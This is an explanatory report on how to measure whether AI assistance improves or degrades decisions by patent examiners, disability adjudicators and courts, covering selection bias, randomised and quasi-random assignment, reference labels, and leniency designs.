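# Measuring whether AI assistance improves or degrades expert adjudication

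## What is AI-assisted adjudication, and why is its effect on quality hard to see?

Adjudication means deciding individual cases under general rules, such as whether an invention deserves a patent, whether a claimant is too disabled to work, or whether a creditor may collect a debt. In AI-assisted adjudication, an official still signs the decision, but machine-learning software does some of the preparatory work, such as searching for relevant documents, checking a draft for mistakes, or proposing an answer. In this report, "examiner" refers to patent examiners, disability examiners, judges, and the court attorneys who screen files for judges.

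Public bodies with very large caseloads have adopted such tools largely to keep pace. The figures that agencies usually publish cannot show whether the tools make decisions more or less accurate.

### Three systems that decide cases in bulk

A patent lets its owner exclude others from making or using an invention for up to 20 years. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) employed 8,944 patent examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024 and received about 527,000 new applications that year, or about 59 per examiner, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the federal Government Accountability Office (GAO). The record starts with the application, which describes the invention and sets out claims that define what the applicant wants to own. The examiner then searches for "prior art" (earlier patents and technical literature) and adds it to the record to find out whether the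 invention is new and not obvious. Examiners have 20 hours per application on average, and the search can take half of that. The time allowed varies with the technology, so an examiner may get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communication.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a medical condition. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, describe its disability programme as the largest adjudicatory system in the United States, with over $200 billion paid to 18 million people in fiscal year 2020. An examiner in a state agency makes the first decision. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before one of roughly 1,500 administrative law judges, then for review by SSA's Appeals Council. SSA's test has five questions: whether the claimant is working,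 whether they have a severe impairment that will last long enough, whether it matches one of about 200 listed impairments (which settles the claim in their favour), and, if not, whether they can still do past work and whether they can do any other work that exists in significant numbers. Claimants may add evidence at reconsideration and again at the hearing, so a judge who reverses a state examiner may have seen evidence the examiner did not. At the appeals level, staff closed 161 cases each in fiscal year 2017, a little over three a week.

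Trial courts can be far more hurried. Americans file about 15 million civil cases a year in state courts, and in many of them the defendant never answers. The plaintiff can then request a default judgment, which is a ruling without a contest. The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff up to 30,000 such requests in debt-collection cases each year. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used caseloads and staffing to estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements before a judge rules. A file averages about 55 pages, so they have between four and five seconds a page. When the same team had law students re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

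### What the tools do

The tools differ in how much of the examiner's judgement they affect. A search tool changes which documents the examiner reads, and a summary changes how much of each one they read. A defect flag points to a possible mistake but leaves the examiner to decide how to fix it. A recommendation proposes the answer, and a drafting tool supplies the wording of the decision.

The USPTO's first AI tools for examiners were for search. The office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the office released More Like This in 2021 and Similarity Search in 2022. More Like This finds documents similar to one the examiner already has, while Similarity Search works from the text of the application. The office made AI search mandatory for every patent application in July 2025 and added three enhanced tools for Similarity Search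 in February 2026. Examiners of design patents, which protect the appearance of a product, got their own image search, DesignVision, in the summer of 2025. It accepts up to seven images per query and covers more than 80 registers around the world, according to IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners*. The office also logs each use in the application's file, which helps anyone who later wants to identify the decisions in which the tool was used.

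Insight, SSA's best-known tool, extracts the findings and reasoning from a written disability decision, compares them with SSA's data on the claimant, and alerts staff to roughly 30 kinds of quality problem. If a decision cites a rule for a certain age group, for example, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. Glaze and colleagues report that appeals staff have had it since late 2017 and hearing offices since late 2018. Hearing office staff run it on draft decisions, while appeals staff run it on decisions that judges have already issued. A newer SSA project centres on case-processing software and IMAGEN, short for Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, the project began receiving federal modernisation money in October 2024, and its aims include flagging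 weak points in the reasons for a decision and giving adjudicators feedback as they work.

Quick Disability Determinations, which SSA was already using when Glaze and colleagues wrote, is closer to recommendation. A predictive model picks out claims with impairments that usually lead to an award, so that the agency can grant them without a costly hearing. The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles court and tested on law students, recommends whether the file satisfies each requirement and cites the passage that supports the recommendation.

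Summarising and drafting are the most recent uses of AI, and trademark work is ahead of patent work. On 1 July 2026 the USPTO gave all its trademark examining attorneys access to Scout LLM, a language model that summarises, researches and drafts, according to the office's *Head of the class*. Patent examiners could not use generative AI for official examination as of late April 2026, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of an agency webinar. Their supervisors were testing a tool, and the office planned small pilots in which AI would summarise inventions, match claims to prior art and outline legal analyses. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reports that the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, has since said that AI agents used by examiners could shorten the review process to one year.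 The process took an average of 27.9 months in February 2026.

Judges mostly choose their own tools. In 2026, LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported on a survey by researchers at Northwestern University with the New York City Bar Association, who wrote to 502 randomly selected federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, while 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents. The 61.6% figure may be unreliable, partly because 50.9% said they did not use AI in their work when asked about tasks rather than named products. The other 390 judges did not reply, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of them used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Judges with strong views on AI may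 well have been the most likely to reply.

### Why the obvious measurements mislead

A tool is easiest to measure by itself, but examiners using a tool with a given benchmark score can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 files right, and an examiner working alone gets 85. An examiner who adopts every answer from the tool gets 90. An examiner who catches half of the tool's mistakes and otherwise follows it gets 95. An examiner who accepts all its mistakes and also overrules it in ten files where it was right gets 80, which is worse than working without the tool. For this reason, Worledge and colleagues centred their evaluation on people working with the Default Assistant, not on the software alone.

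Usage counts are also poor evidence of quality. By September 2023, patent examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with AI search features, but GAO found that the USPTO had not assessed whether the features helped them find more appropriate prior art. Examiners said in the office's surveys that the tools made their work take longer and were not yet useful.

Before-and-after comparisons also leave the effect on quality unclear, although they look more persuasive. The USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026) reports that the stock of unexamined design applications fell by 28% between January 2025 and May 2026, to 62,166, while examiners used DesignVision in each of their searches. This fall concerns speed, and a faster decision can be a worse one. It also has several possible causes. GAO's audit *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) reports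 that, to cut its overall patent backlog, the office required examiners to review more applications and reduced their training while it expanded AI search. The share of examiners leaving each year had risen from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal year 2025. If the tool improved decisions while heavier quotas made them worse, a quality score might not change, and an observer would wrongly conclude that neither had an effect.

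The order of work can also distort the figures. Squires attributes a recent rise in waiting times to a decision to clear the oldest applications first. An analyst who knew only that waits had lengthened after AI search became mandatory might blame the search tools.

Comparing users with non-users in the same month avoids the problem of changing times, but people who choose to use a tool may differ from those who don't. SSA first released Insight in early 2017 to a group of appeals staff for voluntary use. Its internal studies associated use of the tool with better work, but Glaze and colleagues concede that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Staff who volunteer for new software may be more diligent, more comfortable with computers or less pressed for time than their colleagues, and might have done better work anyway. Patent applicants also select themselves. A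 USPTO pilot that offered them AI search results had drawn only 169 petitions for 3,200 places by mid-April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*. A mandate doesn't solve the problem, because once every patent examiner must use AI search on every application, there are no unaided examiners left for comparison.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

None of these comparisons shows the decision that the same examiner would have made in the same case without the tool. Statisticians call a case's two possible results, with the tool and without it, its *potential outcomes*. Suppose we knew how one court attorney would decide each of six default-judgment files both with the tool and without it.

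| File | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | right |
| B | right | wrong |
| C | wrong | right |
| D | wrong | right |
| E | right | right |
| F | wrong | wrong |

Write $Y_i(1)$ for the result in file $i$ with the tool and $Y_i(0)$ for the result without it, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average effect of the tool is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right] = \frac{4}{6}-\frac{3}{6} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

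The tool raises the attorney's accuracy from half to two thirds. It prevents errors on files C and D but causes one on file B, where the attorney would have been right alone but follows a wrong recommendation. This mistake is called over-reliance.

In real life each file gets one decision, so we see only one of its two entries. Suppose the attorney consults the tool only on C, D and F, the files that look hard. Two of those three decisions are right, compared with all three of the decisions made without the tool on A, B and E. The tool appears to lower accuracy by a third, although it helps. It raises accuracy on the hard files by two thirds, since the attorney would have got none of them right alone. But accuracy without the tool is 0 on the hard files and 1 on the easy ones, and this difference of $-1$ is selection bias. Adding the two effects gives $\tfrac{2}{3}-1=-\tfrac{1}{3}$. Selection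 bias can also make a tool look better than it is, for instance when examiners use it mainly on easy cases.

A randomised trial removes the bias by assigning files at random. If researchers pick three of the six files at random for the tool, each file, hard or easy, is equally likely to be decided with or without it. A single draw can still mislead badly. With these six files, the measured effect ranges from minus one third to plus two thirds, depending on the draw, but the average over all 20 possible draws is exactly one sixth, the true effect. With hundreds or thousands of files, a single draw will usually give a result close to the true effect. Researchers can also randomise examiners instead of files, giving the tool to some and not to others, so that what an examiner learns from the tool on one file doesn't affect an "unaided" decision on the next.

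Many offices already assign cases almost at random, by rotation, by docket number or to whoever is free. Economists call this *quasi-random assignment* because each examiner's cases are alike on average within an office and period, even though the office did not design an experiment. Suppose two examiners take alternate files from one pile of 1,000, and the first grants 70% while the second grants 50%. Chance differences between their files could hardly produce a gap that large, so it must come from the examiners.

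This comparison is useful but limited. If only the first examiner has an AI tool, the gap combines the tool's effect with that examiner's own habits. Separating them takes either records from before the tool arrived or many examiners with and without the tool. Applications must also be assigned close to randomly. GAO notes that in October 2020 the USPTO moved to a routing system built to match applications to the technologies in each examiner's past work. Colleagues may therefore receive different mixes of applications, so researchers have to test how close to random the assignment is.

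Even a sound estimate of the average effect can fail to reveal three dangers. First, examiners may rubber-stamp AI output, approving it without reviewing it well enough to detect its errors. Second, examiners who all rely on one tool may go wrong on the same cases, so a second examiner is less likely to catch what the first one missed. Third, examiners who have relied on a tool for years may lose skill and become worse at deciding cases when it fails or is unavailable.

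## What counts as a correct decision?

Marking a decision right or wrong, as in the example of the six default-judgment files, assumes that someone knows the correct answer. In a real evaluation, finding that answer is often the hardest part. Law professors Marcus and Engstrom (2026) call the rates of error in American civil justice "constitutionally intolerable", but testing that claim requires a definition of error. Agencies tend to report things that are easier to count than errors.

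### Accuracy, consistency, leniency and speed

Accuracy is the share of cases that an examiner decides correctly. Consistency is how often different examiners would decide the same case the same way. Leniency is the share of comparable cases in which an examiner grants what the applicant asks for, and speed is the number of cases an examiner decides in a given time. Two examiners who grant every application after a glance would be fast, lenient and perfectly consistent, but their accuracy would only equal the share of applications that should be granted.

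In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Fischman (2014) works out how much grant rates can reveal about consistency and accuracy. He imagines a court whose two judges never disagree because they decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins who is always right, consistency falls and accuracy rises. An AI tool could raise consistency and lower accuracy, since examiners who all follow it will agree more often, including on its mistakes.

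Equal grant rates don't imply agreement either. Suppose examiners A and B would each grant 60 of the same 100 applications. All three rows below fit that description.

| Both grant | Only A grants | Only B grants | Both refuse | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 48 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

The middle row is what to expect if the two decide independently of each other. To get the general rule, write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two grant rates and $g$ for the share of cases that both would grant. A alone grants $r_A-g$ and B alone grants $r_B-g$, so the share in dispute is $D=r_A+r_B-2g$. The overlap $g$ cannot be larger than the smaller grant rate. It also cannot be smaller than zero or than $r_A+r_B-1$, because the two sets of grants have to fit inside 100% of the cases. Substituting these limits gives

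$$|r_A-r_B| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(r_A+r_B,\; 2-r_A-r_B).$$

If examiner A grants 60 of the 100 cases and examiner B grants 40, they disagree on at least 20 cases and possibly on all 100. The minimum holds only if A grants every case that B grants.

Fischman checked the formula on two US Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases and so can be compared directly. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas cast liberal votes 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. From those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%.

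Most examiners work alone, so their rate of disagreement can only be narrowed to a range. A conference draft of Fischman's article estimates this range for 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants that judges of the New York immigration court decided in 2003. The claims were assigned to judges almost at random. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ran from 2% to 89%. Two judges picked at random would have disagreed on between 29% and 52% of the claims.

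The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about accuracy from a grant rate, with the correct answers taking the place of examiner B's decisions. If 60 of 100 applicants deserve to win and A grants 60, A may be right in anywhere from 20 to 100 cases. But if each case has one right answer, widely different grant rates prove that somebody is wrong. On that assumption, Fischman puts the error rate in the asylum cases at 20% or more. If the law leaves a fifth of the cases open, so that either result is acceptable, the minimum falls to 10%. It reaches zero only if the law leaves more than four fifths of them open, which would be surprising.

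These ranges are usually too wide for evaluating a new tool. Fischman warns that the ranges before and after a reform will typically overlap, so grant rates alone cannot show whether consistency went up or down. Having several examiners decide the same files would show which. But judges who know that a case is an exercise, with no advocates or real parties before them, may decide differently than they would in a real case.

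### Later outcomes and selective labels

Some decisions rest on predictions that later events can test. A bail judge, for example, decides whether to release a defendant before trial largely on how likely the defendant is to return to court or commit another offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk-assessment tools in criminal courts, chose this field partly because such outcomes are comparatively clear benchmarks. The legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure.

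In bail cases, the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. They can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but a jailed defendant has no chance to stay away, so they can't tell whether jail was necessary. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge releases 60, and six of them (10%) miss their court date. An algorithm that uses only those three facts recommends releasing all 100. Its failure rate is not necessarily 10%, because anywhere from none to all of the 40 jailed defendants might have missed their court date if released. The rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

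The 10% guess would be sound if the judge had done no better than chance in picking the 40. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges see things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If the judge reads such signs well, the people jailed will be the riskier ones, and the algorithm's failure rate will be above 10%. But a judge who is tired, or who reacts to a defendant's manner, may have jailed people no riskier than the rest.

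Raw accuracy can mislead even when every outcome is known. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will is more than 95% accurate but useless. In disability cases, the decision also changes the outcome. A claimant who loses may take a job out of need, in pain and against medical advice, so later employment doesn't prove the refusal was right.

### Appeals and invalidated patents

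An appeal provides an authoritative second opinion, but it mostly exposes errors made against the person appealing. A veteran who wins benefits has no reason to appeal, so undeserved awards rarely come to light this way. Whether losing parties appeal also depends on their money, their lawyer and the strength of their case. Suppose they appeal 100 of every 1,000 decisions and a court finds fault with 80 of those 100. The fault rate is 80% among appealed decisions, but it could be anything from 8% to 98% among all decisions, because the other 900 were never reviewed.

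A successful appeal does not always mean that the original result was wrong. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over benefits for US military veterans, and those who lose can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that in fiscal years 2019 to 2022 the court sent back, wholly or partly, over 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by the law firm CCK Law, reports that the rate was still about 80% in 2026. But about three quarters of the reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had not explained its findings well enough, and the Board says that the court rarely reverses it outright. Many cases go back because the two sides' lawyers agree to it before a judge examines them, although these agreements generally include an admission of a mistake.

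A language model that drafts fuller reasons could reduce the number of returned cases without changing any outcomes. Veterans would benefit from better explanations and fewer repeat hearings, but the Board would be no better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. Glaze and colleagues note that differences among reviewers can also affect return rates at the Social Security Administration.

Some patent grants are tested later, when a competitor asks a court or the patent office to cancel them. Few patents are worth the cost of a challenge, and those that are tend to be commercially valuable, so they are a poor sample of an examiner's work. A company with millions at stake can also pay for a far longer search than an examiner can do with 20 hours for the whole application. If that search finds an obscure thesis that defeats the patent, the grant was wrong in hindsight, though perhaps reasonable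 given what the examiner could have found. Challenges cannot reveal wrongful refusals, because only granted patents can be challenged. Bail decisions have the same selective labelling problem.

### When an agency grades itself

An agency can avoid the distortions of appeals by drawing cases at random and checking them itself. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by full-time staff attorneys. When reviewers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The random selection also created an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) uses records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare the reviewed decisions with the rest.

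Review did not appreciably change the rate of appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. Appeals are a much better measure here than in the earlier example, because random selection meant that reviewed and unreviewed decisions had the same mix of veterans, lawyers and weak claims. Appeals cannot be used to estimate the Board's overall error rate, but if review had removed many of the errors courts care about, courts should have sent back fewer of the reviewed decisions.

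The Board meanwhile reported accuracy of 91–95%, meaning that reviewers had found no error in that share of the drafts they checked. But *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back about three quarters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all sampled decisions and the second only those that veterans chose to appeal. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by Ho and David Marcus on the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research website, reports a more damaging comparison, based on the same decisions for both, in which the Board's reviewers found defective reasoning at one sixth of the rate that the court did.

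This lenient marking helps explain why the reviews achieved so little. If reviewers fault only 5–9% of drafts, they can improve at most 5–9% of them, even if judges fix every fault. Ho and colleagues argue that the failure was probably by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy figure. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and say that the Board used the programme to placate Congress. David Ames, an author of both studies, had run the review office, so he has valuable inside knowledge but was hardly a neutral observer.

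How an agency defines an error can change its reported accuracy by several percentage points. The Board reported 87% accuracy for fiscal year 2001, but GAO calculated that the rate would have been 92% without format errors that no court would act on. In its 2023 audit, GAO found that reviewers were counting an error only if the Board considered it "undebatable" and most of the team and its chief agreed. By that standard, 144 of 1,779 drafts in the newer of the Board's two appeal systems contained errors in fiscal year 2022, for an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a target of 92%. Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether they followed it.

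A figure calculated this way can also stay high when faster work lowers the quality of decisions. The Board's output rose by 62% in one year, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and it still reported 94% accuracy, according to SIEPR. One judge told the researchers that he had signed decisions he would never have signed in earlier years. If the Board had introduced an AI drafting tool that year, a steady 94% would have been almost no evidence that the tool was safe.

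### Re-examining cases independently

A better standard for most evaluations is a *reference label*, the answer that qualified people reach when they re-examine a case carefully and independently. The evaluator draws a random sample of both grants and refusals and removes the original decision and any AI output from each file. Two or more reviewers decide each case separately, with more time than the examiner had, and another reviewer settles any disagreements. Law students' re-examination of 188 Los Angeles default judgments is a small example of what this method can uncover.

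Glaze and colleagues report that when the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council set out to make its work more uniform, it settled on four requirements for a good decision: correct facts, adequate procedure, support in the case file, and compliance with agency policy. A decision can reach the right result and still fail on procedure, so it helps if reviewers label results and reasons separately.

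Disagreement among the reviewers is useful information. Fischman discusses the assumption that the decision nearly all judges would reach must be the legally correct one. This is reasonable when reviewers represent the profession well, but it fails when they share a blind spot. When careful reviewers split evenly, the law may allow either answer, and labelling one answer correct would count a legitimate difference of judgement as an error. An evaluator can report those cases separately.

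Reference labels contain mistakes too. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the examiner is right with probability $a$, the label is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = aq+(1-a)(1-q) = (1-q)+a(2q-1).$$

If labels are 90% accurate and a tool raises examiners' accuracy from 80% to 90%, their measured accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, so a ten-point gain looks like eight. That is tolerable because the evaluation still shows an improvement. The problem is much worse if the reviewers use the same AI tool as the examiners, because their labels will repeat some of its mistakes, which will then be counted as correct. Reviewers who work from paper also miss whatever a judge learned by watching a witness. And nobody can re-examine 100,000 cases a year with this much care.

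### When the right answer is fixed in advance

In experiments with invented cases, the designer builds in the right answer, so no one has to search for it. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, a case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had tested on 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car accident, and her losses for pain and similar harm come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

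Some judges received a version in which the court sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. For others, the court sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also swapped the two states' roles and varied which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions. The judges had 50 minutes and the full legal materials.

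The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and older models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-4.1, one of the weakest, was consistent but wrong half the time. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always preferred the state where the parties lived. Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs of one model are more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 judges. The perfect score therefore shows that GPT-5 is reliable on this problem, but it is little evidence of how often GPT-5 would err across a varied caseload.

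The cap on damages apparently influenced the judges' mistakes, while sympathy for one party had no clear effect. The law called for the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in 31%. When the South Dakota standard pointed to the state with the cap, only 18% of judges followed it if the plaintiff was the sympathetic party, and 33% if the defendant was. Each version had only about eight judges, so these percentages are rough. They are consistent with many judges thinking it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages.

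Some of these "errors" may not be errors. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always selects the state where the parties live. One judge who chose the other state gave respectable reasons, including that the car was rented and the plaintiff treated there. If the standard allows that answer, the gap between GPT-5 and the judges shrinks but doesn't disappear, because GPT-5 also did significantly better under Wyoming's rule, which leaves little room for argument.

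An earlier experiment raises the same doubt. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave an older model, GPT-4o, a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in a study by Spamann and Klöhn. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal, a difference with no bearing on the legal question. The precedent in the file favoured either conviction or acquittal. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character, as law students had done in a parallel study, while the judges leaned towards the sympathetic defendant. Few people would conclude from these results that law students are better than federal judges at deciding cases.

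Legal realists, who hold that judges respond to justice and policy as well as to rules, can interpret both results in the judges' favour. On this view, bending a rule to avoid an unjust result is part of a judge's job and helps the law to develop. The damages case gives this view some support. The model applied the Kansas damages cap every time, but the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down in 2019, after the judges had taken part, and 14 state supreme courts have rejected caps of this kind.

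The case for following the rule is that people can plan around it and that it treats like cases alike. The Kansas court struck down the cap openly, on the basis of the right to a jury trial, and its ruling bound everyone. A trial judge who avoids the cap by choosing another state's law helps one plaintiff, while the next, before a stricter judge, gets a third as much. The war-crimes result is even harder to defend, because a defendant's remorse is irrelevant to what the prosecution must prove.

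The argument for rules is stronger in high-volume adjudication. A court attorney checking whether a debt collector has filed the required documents has little to decide beyond the checklist, and a disability claimant's result should not depend on an examiner's sympathies. Discretion matters more where the law itself calls for judgement, as when a patent examiner asks whether an invention was obvious. The choice of standard can even determine whether a tool appears to help or harm. A tool that persuaded judges to apply the cap whenever the law required it would raise measured accuracy if the labels came from the written rule, but lower it if they came from a panel of experienced judges who, like their colleagues, disliked caps. An evaluator has to choose one of these standards and state it before seeing any results.

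## What does random case assignment reveal about examiners?

Where cases reach examiners more or less at random, researchers can learn a good deal without labelling any decision right or wrong. A large gap between two examiners' grant rates must come from something the examiners did, and so must a later gap between their two groups of applicants in an outcome such as employment.

Economists combine the two gaps to estimate how a grant affects people who get one only because of who decided their case. They call this method a *leniency design*, and *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains how to use it. The method measures how much the decision depends on which examiner gets the case, and how that decision affects the applicant. It cannot identify which examiner decided correctly.

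### Dividing one gap by another

Suppose the two examiners in the earlier example, who split 1,000 files, are deciding disability claims. A grants 70% and B grants 50%. Two years later, 130 of A's 500 claimants have jobs, compared with 160 of B's 500. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Claimants | Files in each half | Working later if A decides | Working later if B decides |
|---|---|---|---|
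| Both would grant | 250 | 25 | 25 |
| Only A would grant | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Both would refuse | 150 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 500 | 130 | 160 |

Researchers see the totals and the grant rates but not the separate rows. The totals are enough, because claimants in the first and third rows get the same answer from either examiner and so cancel out. The whole gap of 30 jobs comes from the 100 claimants in the second row, so benefits lower their employment by 30 percentage points. With $\bar{y}$ for the average outcome and $p$ for the grant rate, the calculation is

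$$\hat\beta=\frac{\bar{y}_A-\bar{y}_B}{p_A-p_B}=\frac{0.26-0.32}{0.70-0.50}=-0.30.$$

Comparing the claimants A approved with those A refused would give a different answer. Of the 350 who received benefits, 45 work (13%), compared with 85 of the 150 who did not receive them (57%). This 44-point gap overstates the effect of benefits, because the people A refused were already more able to work.

Statisticians call the examiner's leniency an *instrument*, something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The answer applies only to the claimants in the second row, whom economists call compliers. Benefits might have a very different effect on the 250 people whom both examiners would approve.

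### Disability claims, startups and bail

Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, applied the method to 2.2 million claims that about 8,700 state examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. Managers at 12 offices told the researchers that software assigned nearly all new claims in rotation. Excluding the top and bottom 1% of values, examiners' initial grant rates ranged from 17% to 64%. Part of that spread reflected differences in the kinds of claims examiners received, but considerable variation remained after the researchers adjusted for those differences.

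Claimants turned down by the first examiner could appeal, and about three quarters of those who did eventually won, so the researchers looked at who ended up with benefits. For the 2005 claims, an examiner with a grant rate ten percentage points higher raised a claimant's chance of eventually receiving benefits by 2.04 points and lowered the chance of working two years later by 0.57 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 28 points, which is how much higher employment would have been without benefits. French and Song compared the administrative law judges who hear appeals and got a similar figure of 26 points.

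Maestas and colleagues estimate that 23% of claimants were on the margin, meaning that their first examiner determined whether they ever received benefits. Another 57% would have received benefits regardless of who that examiner was, and 20% would never have received them. The 23% covers the full range of examiners, from those who grant almost nothing to those who grant everything. Excluding the most extreme 1% at each end lowers the figure to just under 11%. If every claim went to an examiner of average leniency for the office, only about 2% of final results would change. An AI tool that only evened out examiners' leniency would therefore change few final results. It could still spare many people an appeal, since about 60% of initial decisions depended on the examiner.

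Marginal claims were more common where the evidence leaves more to judgement, making up 32% of claims for mental disorders but 16% of those for muscle and bone conditions. The effect of benefits on work also varied, from zero for the most severely impaired marginal claimants to 50 points for the least impaired. These findings show that another examiner in the same office would have decided the marginal claims differently, but they don't prove that particular decisions were wrong.

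In *What Is a Patent Worth?*, Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2020) studied startups' first applications to the US patent office. Startups that won a patent because they drew a lenient examiner had, on average, 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later. The researchers think a patent helps a startup raise the money to turn its idea into a product, according to NBER's *Patent Awards Stoke Startup Growth*.

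Bail judges differ in how often they jail defendants before trial. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used those differences to estimate the effects of pre-trial detention. They found that detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and that it reduced later employment in the formal economy. Detention had no net effect on future crime.

The same division partly gets around the problem of selective labels. In the earlier example, a judge released 60 of 100 defendants and six of them missed court. If a more lenient judge with comparable defendants releases 70 and nine miss court, the ten extra releases account for three extra failures, a rate of 30% compared with the stricter judge's 10%. Researchers still learn nothing about the 30 defendants whom both judges jailed.

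### What the method assumes

The division gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. The first is that assignment within an office and period is as good as random. To test this, researchers check whether lenient and strict examiners received similar cases. Maestas and colleagues added claimants' characteristics to their model one group at a time. The estimated link between leniency and benefits fell from 0.29 to 0.24 when they added the type of impairment, which some offices considered when giving cases to new examiners. Age, past earnings and other characteristics made little further difference.

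Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues run a similar check on patents, replacing the outcome with a fact from before assignment. Leniency cannot change how many rounds of venture capital a startup raised before applying, so any apparent effect would be a warning of imbalance. Seven of their eight checks found no statistically significant imbalance, and the venture capital check was fairly precise. The European Patent Office's decision on the same invention is a more direct sign of quality, but only 3,287 applications had one, and the estimate's margin of error is about ±42 percentage points, so this check could easily miss a serious imbalance.

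The second assumption, called *exclusion*, is that examiners affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. Disability examiners probably violate it. A strict examiner pushes more people into long appeals, during which they cannot earn much without losing their eligibility, and their skills may fade. People who drew the most lenient examiners waited about 125 fewer days for a final decision than people who drew average ones. Maestas and colleagues borrowed an estimate that each month of waiting lowers later employment by 0.4 points, and added back four months' worth. For 2005 this gives

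$$\frac{0.057+0.016}{0.204}\approx 0.36,$$

so the effect of benefits grows from 28 points to about 36. A fairly small side effect can matter a lot because the calculation divides it by a small number.

Feng and Jaravel (2020), in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, give reason to doubt exclusion for patents, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider plausible because examiners make a relatively narrow decision. Examiners also negotiate a patent's wording, and the number of words per claim grows by 57% on average between application and grant, which tends to narrow or clarify what the owner can control. Among granted patents, those from lenient examiners, who asked for fewer changes, were more likely to end up in court and to be invalid. A startup that draws a lenient examiner may therefore have a better chance of getting a patent, but also get one that is broader and more likely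 to be invalid. If so, the growth that Farre-Mensa and colleagues measured partly reflects the kind of patent the startup got.

Researchers can test for some side effects by checking whether leniency predicts them. If leniency predicts how many months a review takes, for example, speed may explain part of the result. Researchers can only test the side effects they think of and have data on.

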